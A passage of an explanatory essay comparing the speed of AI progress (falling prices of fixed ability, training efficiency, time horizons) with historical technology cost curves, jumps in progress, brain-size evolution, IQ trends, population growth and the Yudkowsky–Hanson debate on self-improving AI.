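where n(t) is a random shock that averages zero and has a typical size K. This is a random walk with drift: each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a lucky breakthrough lowers every later cost as well. If K is zero, the cost follows a smooth exponential. If K is much larger than μ, it lurches up and down around a slow trend.

Farmer and Lafond's estimates show how far real technologies are from the smooth case. For transistors, μ is 0.50 and K is 0.24, so the cost falls by between 23% and 52% in about two years out of three. For solar modules, μ is 0.10 and K is 0.15, so under the model their price rises in about one year in four. For DNA sequencing, μ is 0.84 and K is 0.83, so the change in an ordinary year ranges from almost none to a fivefold fall.

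Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies in the main analysis, volatility (K) is roughly 0.02 + 0.76μ, where μ is the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations, but they had no reason to expect the pattern beforehand.

They also looked for signs of rare, very large jumps. If such jumps had produced much of the progress, most forecast errors would be small and a few would be enormous. They found little evidence of this pattern. Trends did sometimes break, but the breaks weren't large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. But many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly points, and most cover chemicals, so they would rarely include a kind of jump that happens once a century.

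Not every technology improves. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890.

### Yearly rates compared

The closest AI equivalent to the cost of a transistor is the price of a fixed level of ability. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, that price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 9-fold a year for game-like puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

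*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived prices with records of how much text each model processed during a test. It found that the price of achieving a given score on science questions and competition mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices fell only 1.7-fold a year across the whole market.

In the table below, a yearly factor of 2 means that the same money buys twice as much after a year or, for training efficiency, that the same amount of computing goes twice as far. The AI hardware figure comes from Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar improved by about 30% a year. The battery figure uses Epoch's data as reported in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

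| Technology | Data | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 34 years, Farmer and Lafond | 1.1 | 7 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024, Tom's Hardware | 1.15 | 5 years |
| AI hardware | Rahman | 1.3 | 2.6 years |
| Memory chips | 37 years, Farmer and Lafond | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Transistors | 38 years, Farmer and Lafond | 1.65 | 17 months |
| DNA sequencing | 13 years, Farmer and Lafond | 2.3 | 10 months |
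| AI training efficiency | Most recent central estimates | 3 to 20 | 7.6 to 2.8 months |
| Fixed AI ability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Fixed AI ability, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Fixed AI ability, cheapest route | Since 2023, Emberson and Roodman | 13 | 3.2 months |

AI hardware improves no faster than older kinds of chip did, so most of the fall in price has other causes. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. After also removing the gains from hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about 3 each year.

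Emberson and Roodman estimate that the price of AI fell 4 times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of batteries. These ratios appear to compare logarithmic rates. A 13-fold fall in price per year is a logarithmic rate of 2.56, and an eighteenth of that is 0.14, which matches the 100-fold fall in battery prices over 33 years.

The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because its record covers about three years and the others cover decades. A technology's price can fall very quickly for a few years and then fall more slowly. Even for DNA sequencing, Emberson and Roodman's longer series implies that the price fell by a factor of 1.9 a year, instead of Farmer and Lafond's 2.3.

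For a 13-fold yearly fall, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies a K of about 2, so an average over three years could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The long-run rate might be anything from 4-fold to 40-fold a year. This estimate is rough and applies the formula to a much faster fall than any in their data, but it is a good reason not to treat 13 as a constant.

The price of any one ability doesn't fall at a constant rate either. Hindustan Times reports that it drops by 66% a quarter when the ability is new and by 32% a quarter after two years. These rates amount to 75-fold and 5-fold drops a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on GPQA Diamond, a test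 of graduate-level science. The price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

### Price per token and price per task

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much.

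Reasoning models use many tokens per task, and agents use even more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model typically uses to answer a single reasoning question. Much of the difference comes from the agent software resending the same material to the model at every step.

An earlier Epoch study compared prices per token and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the tokens used. They also studied a later period and included many more models.

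Token counts can't explain why Zhu's estimate is lower still, since his is also a price per token. He was measuring a different thing. The other studies follow models that offer the best value at each level of ability, while Zhu built the kind of index that a statistical agency might use for a whole market. He combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score for each model and fitted

log price = α + β × ability + δ(month)

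The δ terms measure how the price of the same ability changes from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026 they fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.4 each year. An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead released a better one at a similar price.

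As a result, the price of ability fell in steps. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, mostly because cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. The pattern resembles Eldredge and Gould's account of fossils, in which each species stays much the same until another replaces it. But the steps were small. The largest, in September, cut the price by 21%, which equals about five months of progress at the average rate.

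Zhu's rate depends heavily on how he measures ability. Leaving out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training hardly changed the models' ranking but changed the distances between them and lowered the rate from 0.51 to 0.34. A different treatment of measurement error raised it to 0.89. His data don't show whether the price per task fell or rose, because the token counts come from a single period in summer 2026. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's price frontier, so they don't test the 13-fold estimate.

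Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run one version of o3 on the ARC-AGI benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, progress on it was about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference for competition mathematics and programming.

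### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress to see how likely one might be in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units, had been gaining 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took only five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

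AI Impacts examined 37 trends (38 in its fuller report). It found ten events that were each clearly equal to more than 100 years of earlier progress, and five clearly equal to between 10 and 100 years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular to tell whether this was remarkable.

The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, clear jumps of over a century accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress on average. The size of a jump also depended on which curve the researchers used for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of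 a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier data better.

Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. For the speed of sending a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

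Jumps were most common in trends that tracked a single feature, such as a ship's size or a building's height. Of 16 such trends, 11 contained a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, counting unclear cases. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and none of them contained a jump that large.

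Steady progress can produce a jump when a technology has to pass a threshold before it counts. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly all the way. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. AI could produce a similar jump on a measure such as the time needed to finish a job unaided. Agents already work faster than people on tasks they can complete, so the record time could fall sharply once they can reliably finish the job.

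Two of the trends concerned AI. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's success in image recognition in 2012 wasn't a jump of that size either, although the trend before it was based on only two years of competition results.

Emberson and Roodman estimate that the price of a given AI ability falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would require the price to fall by a factor of about 138 billion at once. Explosives improved much more slowly, becoming only about four times as powerful per unit of weight in the thousand years before nuclear weapons.

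*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, examines whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) might be more likely than other technologies to advance in a sudden jump. One argument for a jump is that developers could copy the first such system onto thousands of computers at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that the new system would usually replace one that was only slightly worse. The group found none of the arguments for a jump convincing but considers the question open. It wrote this before finishing its survey, which persuaded it that jumps in technology are more common than it had thought.

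Algorithms outside AI are a closer comparison than ships or bridges. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), using 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers. Each family contains the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all since the first method, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

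As with merge sort, a faster algorithm can save far more steps on big problems than on small ones. Replacing a method that needs 2ⁿ steps for n items with one that needs n³ hardly matters for 10 items (1,000 steps instead of 1,024), but for 100 items it cuts the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to one million.

Sherry and Thompson's method makes progress look more abrupt than it would seem to users. They counted how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and ignored constant factors, so they would not have counted a change that made an old method twice as fast. Still, their results make AI's history look less unusual, because it is quite ordinary in a field of algorithms for one invention to supply most of the gain and dozens of refinements to supply the rest.

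### Testing Kurzweil's law

Computing is Kurzweil's best example of new technologies replacing old ones in time to keep progress exponential or faster. On his chart, calculations per second per dollar keep rising through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Farmer and Lafond cite other studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods.

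The growth rate has fallen within the latest of these technologies. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years. It also reports that S-curves fit the history of transistors reasonably well. A series of S-curves can therefore describe the data without producing the double exponential Kurzweil claims.

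In other fields the successor has sometimes come very late. No structure was taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. Ship size grew faster than exponentially until the 1860s, but apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for another forty years. Kurzweil could answer that his law is mainly about information technology, but Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve along the same kind of curve as other technologies, only faster.

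Kurzweil also applied his law to the whole history of life and technology. He listed milestones from the first cells to the personal computer and plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the earlier one happened. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, which he took as evidence of acceleration. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the early milestones arbitrarily.

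A selection of milestones that favours recent events would produce the same line even if progress had not accelerated. Suppose a historian picks milestones 81,000, 27,000, 9,000, 3,000 and 1,000 years ago, because people know and care more about recent events. The gaps are then 54,000, 18,000, 6,000 and 2,000 years. Each gap is two-thirds of the earlier milestone's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that such a chart would seem to climax in the present no matter when somebody drew it.

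Kurzweil replied by combining 15 lists of milestones compiled by other people, which gave much the same line. This answers the charge that he chose the events himself, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because the compilers were also looking back from the present.

The choice of measure can hide a slowdown as well. In a recent update of Kurzweil's computing chart, the last seven points are Nvidia graphics processors. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which suits AI but not every program, and a chart of ordinary processors would show far fewer calculations per dollar. Switching to the new chips may be the kind of succession that Kurzweil describes. But an analyst who can choose the best machine and the best measure after seeing the results can find an exponential in almost any history.

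Farmer and Lafond's data are a fairer test because the two researchers collected whatever cost records they could find. Steady exponential improvement is common in those data, but the annual fall in cost ranges from about 1% to more than 50%, and a fifth of the technologies showed no clear improvement.

AI prices fit Kurzweil's pattern over a short period, since the price of each ability falls quickly and then more slowly, while the prices of newer abilities start to fall steeply. But nearly all the models in those price records are Transformers, so the records don't show whether another design would arrive in time if the Transformer reached its limits.

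## How AI compares with the growth of human intelligence

Human intelligence has also grown, at very different speeds. Our ancestors' brains became larger over millions of years, intelligence test scores rose during the twentieth century, and people have been adding to shared knowledge since before written records. Each kind of growth has its own curve, and not all of them can be measured on a scale that allows comparison with AI.

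### Brain size

Hominins are modern humans and all the extinct relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Brains don't fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), the earliest hominins had brains of around 350 millilitres, and our own species reached an average of 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age. That is slightly more than two doublings in seven million years.

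Most of this growth in brain size came late. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils from the last 3.2 million years. The natural logarithm of brain volume rose by 0.416 per million years, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.416, or about 1.7 million years. At 25 years per generation, each doubling took about 67,000 generations, and a one-litre brain gained on average about 0.01 millilitres per generation. Earlier growth was much slower. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a volume of 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus* about three million years ago, which implies that brain volume had until then doubled every 11 million years.

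Brain size could have changed far faster than it did, but nearly all the changes between generations cancelled out. Gingerich infers from the scatter of the fossils that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as biologists find in field studies of living species. That is roughly 1.5% of brain volume, so brains would have doubled within 50 generations if every change had been an increase.

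Researchers still dispute whether brain growth was gradual or came in steps. When Gingerich grouped the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years, he found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago. He found little change between those periods or from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago. Brains have shrunk slightly since the second period of growth. These are steps only on a geological scale, because even the shorter period of growth lasted half a million years, or 20,000 generations.

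*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether brains grew gradually within each species or mainly when new species formed, as punctuated equilibrium would predict. The team analysed 285 skulls, allowed for body size, and repeated each analysis on 1,000 possible family trees and sets of fossil dates. Brains grew over time within species, and the number of times a lineage had split into new species didn't predict brain size. Growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

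The result depends partly on how researchers assign fossils to species. If they give one name to two successive species, a change between species looks like a change within one. Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and got similar results, but *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* still finds too many long periods without change for a gradual process within species. The two statistical studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both find little growth in the early species and fast growth in the last 700,000 years. They differ mainly over the pause in between. Gingerich's series also pools several species and doesn't adjust for body size.

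### IQ scores and the Flynn effect

An intelligence quotient (IQ) compares a person's test result with those of other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points. They periodically have to add harder questions because people keep answering more of the old ones correctly, according to TimesLIVE's *Smarter every year?* (2015). This rise in scores is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a social scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s.

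*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41 points a year, while scores for crystallised intelligence, which draws on learned knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 0.21.

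The rise in intelligence test scores was uneven. Gains were smaller in Europe during the Second World War, according to the University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance*, and they weakened in recent decades. But *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes a steady gain of about three points per decade in the United States for roughly a century.

In some countries, scores have fallen. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reports that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply. Some researchers blame such declines on less able people having more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this explanation in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing brothers in Norwegian military records. Scores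 rose among men born from 1962 to about 1975 and fell among those born later, and brothers within the same families showed the same rise and fall. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families had children can't explain the pattern. Something in the environment must have changed, such as schooling, health or how young people spend their time. Swedish records cited in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (2023) also contradict the fertility explanation, because men with higher scores had more children.

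Part of the Norwegian decline may come from the tests. One explanation in the Nordic review is that young people now use digital tools for arithmetic and that the vocabulary questions are out of date. The tests are a less likely explanation for the decline in Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found a loss of about five points per decade in reasoning with figures, after checking that the questions measured the same ability in the same way in each year. Scores had already fallen significantly by 2018, so pandemic school closures can't be the whole cause.

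It is also unclear whether the earlier gains in scores reflected gains in intelligence. At 0.28 points a year, an average person of 2013 would score about 129 by the standards of 1909, a level fewer than 3% of people reached at the time. An average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Few people believe that half the population of 1909 was near or below that threshold. Flynn concluded in 1987 that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

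Schooling and practice with abstract puzzles could raise IQ scores without making people much better at anything else. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor called g. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while the links between abilities weakened. This suggests that people became more specialised, with their separate skills improving more than any general ability. Even so, skill with abstract problems is useful in itself, and better nutrition and medical care may have improved children's brain development.

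### Cumulative culture and population growth

Someone with a Stone Age brain can learn calculus today because earlier generations worked it out and wrote it down. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, in which people learn a skill from others, improve it slightly, and pass on the improved version. Much of this progress is mutation-like, because no one has to understand the whole process. The forum post *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes it as a second evolutionary search that runs on many people's brains at once and continues after those people die.

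Knowledge has no natural unit, but population is a reasonable substitute for most of history. Before about 1800, better farming and tools mostly fed more people instead of making each person much richer. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). Let P be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

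Y = A × P^α

where α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Population grows until output per person (A × P^(α−1)) falls to the minimum people need, so P is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). More people also have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at no extra cost. Kremer therefore assumed that technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Together these assumptions give

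dP/dt = k × P², with the solution P = C / (T − t)

where k is a constant, C is 1/k, and T is the date at which this hyperbolic curve would reach infinity.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to population records in 1960, and put the infinite date at Friday 13 November 2026. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner later used the round figures C = 200 billion and T = 2025:

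| Year | Formula, billions | Usual estimate, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 1650 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 40 | 7.8 |

The fit is good for three centuries and then fails. Population growth peaked at slightly above 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. It slowed because parents in richer countries had fewer children, not because ideas had run out. Better technology therefore no longer produced proportionally more people to have ideas. Kremer allowed for this by making population growth fall once incomes are high enough.

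The evidence from before 1650 is much weaker. Kremer took many of his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticised such data in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023) because many of the numbers are guesses. If a demographer fills a gap by assuming smooth growth, a smooth curve will fit the result. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that we can't tell from the early data whether growth accelerated continuously or was slow until it sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Some reconstructions show faster growth in the last few millennia BC than in the centuries that followed, which doesn't fit a single hyperbola.

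Another of Kremer's tests relies less on exact numbers. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time European ships arrived. The regions did rank in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. However, the test compares only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

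Population size can't be the only influence on invention. The researcher S. V. Tsirel objected that most inventions came from a few places in particular periods, such as ancient Greece and Song China, while huge populations elsewhere invented little. Kremer's mechanism is therefore plausible over very long periods but explains little about any one century.

Kremer's loop is the closest historical parallel to AI that improves itself. In both cases, better technology supports more researchers, who improve the technology further. Kremer's simplest version leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which would weaken the feedback. Falling birth rates stopped the human loop. They have no direct equivalent for AI, because a company can spend extra income on more chips, although chips, electricity and money still limit growth in other ways.

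### Which measures can be compared

IQ can't supply a growth rate to compare with AI's. Someone with an IQ of 130 scored higher than about 98% of people, but we can't say how many times more intelligent they are, because the scale has no zero that stands for no intelligence. A doubling time for IQ is therefore undefined. The scale also stops working at very high scores. By definition, about one person in 77 billion would have an IQ of 200, and 77 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive, so no test designer could find a comparison group for an AI at that level.

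The Epoch Capabilities Index, like IQ, has an arbitrary zero, so doubling a score on either has no clear meaning. Doublings are well defined for time horizons and training efficiency, which have true zeros. But doubling a time horizon is not the same as doubling intelligence, and no one has comparable records of how human abilities changed over the centuries.

Brain volume has a true zero, but it measures the size of an organ rather than an ability. Among humans, its correlation with IQ is only about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. Volume is more like a model's parameter count, which is also a poor guide to ability unless one knows how the parts work together.

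| Measure | Pace | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hominin brain volume, last 3.2 million years | Doubled every 1.7 million years | Slightly down |
| IQ, 1909–2013 | Up 2.8 points per decade | Slower, and down in some countries |
| World population, late 1960s | On course to double in 34 years | Growing, but more slowly |
| AI time horizon, METR's November 2026 update | Doubles every 3.6 months | Up |

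The processes behind the rows can be compared, although the rows can't be ranked as rates of growing intelligence. Genes spread only as people grow up and have children. In a population of 500,000, a gene that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years, to spread to everyone. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only three months after Opus 4.5, and could use a method that worked for one model directly in the next. Culture also changes much faster than genes, since a useful technique can spread within a lifetime.

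Another advantage of AI is that a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers within hours. Surgeons can't copy their skill to colleagues, so each new surgeon needs years of training. The company doesn't have to repeat the model's training, but every copy needs its own chips to run. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them bring less variety than a thousand people.

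The human record is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating AI progress. Brain size, test scores and population growth all rose for a long time before they levelled off or fell. Growth in AI's time horizon hasn't slowed yet, but the data cover only seven years.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues from the history of the human brain that AI could improve itself very quickly. Natural selection is a slow, blind process, yet it turned the brain of *Australopithecus* into ours within a few million years. He sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. If brains didn't become sharply harder to improve as they got better, he argues, an AI that redesigns itself shouldn't either, and each gain would make it better at finding the next.

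He supports this with the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking were worth little, evolution would shrink the brain and use the energy elsewhere, just as someone with enough light in a room buys efficient bulbs to lower the bill. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

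Mutations with very small benefits usually disappear by chance, so Yudkowsky thinks evolution would have almost stopped improving the brain if the improvements had become tiny. He also thinks other species would have nearly caught up with ours if returns had fallen steeply, since ours would have spent ages on each small advance.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the fossils prove rising returns. Competition between hominins probably depended more and more on thinking, so selection for better brains grew stronger, and this could have produced faster growth even if improvements were no easier to find. He also accepts that runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the cleverest mate, could have rewarded small mental gains out of proportion to their usefulness.

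Another objection is that even if intelligence almost never evolves, we could only observe a planet where it did. Yudkowsky replies with a result about lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks that each usually take much longer. The few who succeed will, on average, have spent about equal time on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in evolution should be spread across Earth's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short to contain one, although earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, may have been that unlikely.

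His argument is weaker as a numerical estimate. He describes the returns to evolution as linear or somewhat better. In the research equation, linear returns mean that r is 1, the threshold for an explosion. But r depends on cumulative effort, and nobody knows when to start counting. If we count from the first nervous systems, about 600 million years ago, the last three million years added only 0.5% to evolution's total effort, yet brain volume tripled. That would make r more than 200, which is absurd. The fossils are evidence against a steep fall in returns, but they can't show whether r is 0.8 or 1.2 for AI.

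Newer biology also weakens the link between brain size and the value of intelligence. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, larger brains evolve because brain size is genetically linked to the development of egg-producing follicles in the ovaries, not because selection favours larger brains directly. This happens only when life is hard and knowledge seems to accumulate across generations. If the model is right, a larger brain isn't clear evidence that extra thinking brought a net benefit. However, this is one model, and it doesn't explain how hominins sustained an organ that uses so much energy unless the brain was of some use.

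### Hanson's reply that culture did most of the work

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after the two debated at a private event, Hanson answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's case. He argued that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they could accumulate insights through culture. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider travels gave people more uses for it. Once humans had enough culture, they could dominate the planet without a fundamentally better kind of brain.

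Hanson's strongest evidence is the pattern of growth. The number of early humans began to grow faster, rather than jumping immediately. He sees the same pattern after farming and industry began, and concludes that all three changes improved the way innovations spread. The timing of more recent growth supports him, since nearly all the growth in human power came in the last 10,000 years, while brains shrank slightly. Genes kept changing in that period, but many of the known changes concern diet and skin colour.

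The threshold also explains why chimpanzees never caught up. In a 2008 comment on *How is this not a surface analogy?*, Hanson pointed out that a useful gene can't cross from one species to another, so the first human advances could spread only as humans spread. Ideas pass between human groups by imitation and conversation, which limits how far ahead an inventor can get. He expects AI developers to be more like human groups than separate species.

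Yudkowsky accepts that culture multiplied what individual brains could do, but doubts that the gain was a one-off. He argues that people still communicate slowly and can't pass on a skill whole, so humanity may be only 1% of the way past the threshold for accumulating knowledge. AI systems that copy what they have learned could go much further. He also argues that culture and intelligence depend on each other, because chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra even if they could share thoughts directly. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

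The history of language models fits parts of both accounts. Hanson predicted in 2011 that powerful AI would owe its abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and today's models did learn from an enormous amount of human writing on enormous computers. But Yudkowsky expected general insights to matter, and the Transformer, a general method that worked across many subjects, made much better use of that writing. The models started with culture that people had taken thousands of years to accumulate, and they can't gain it a second time. Further progress needs new discoveries, better practice material or better ways of learning.
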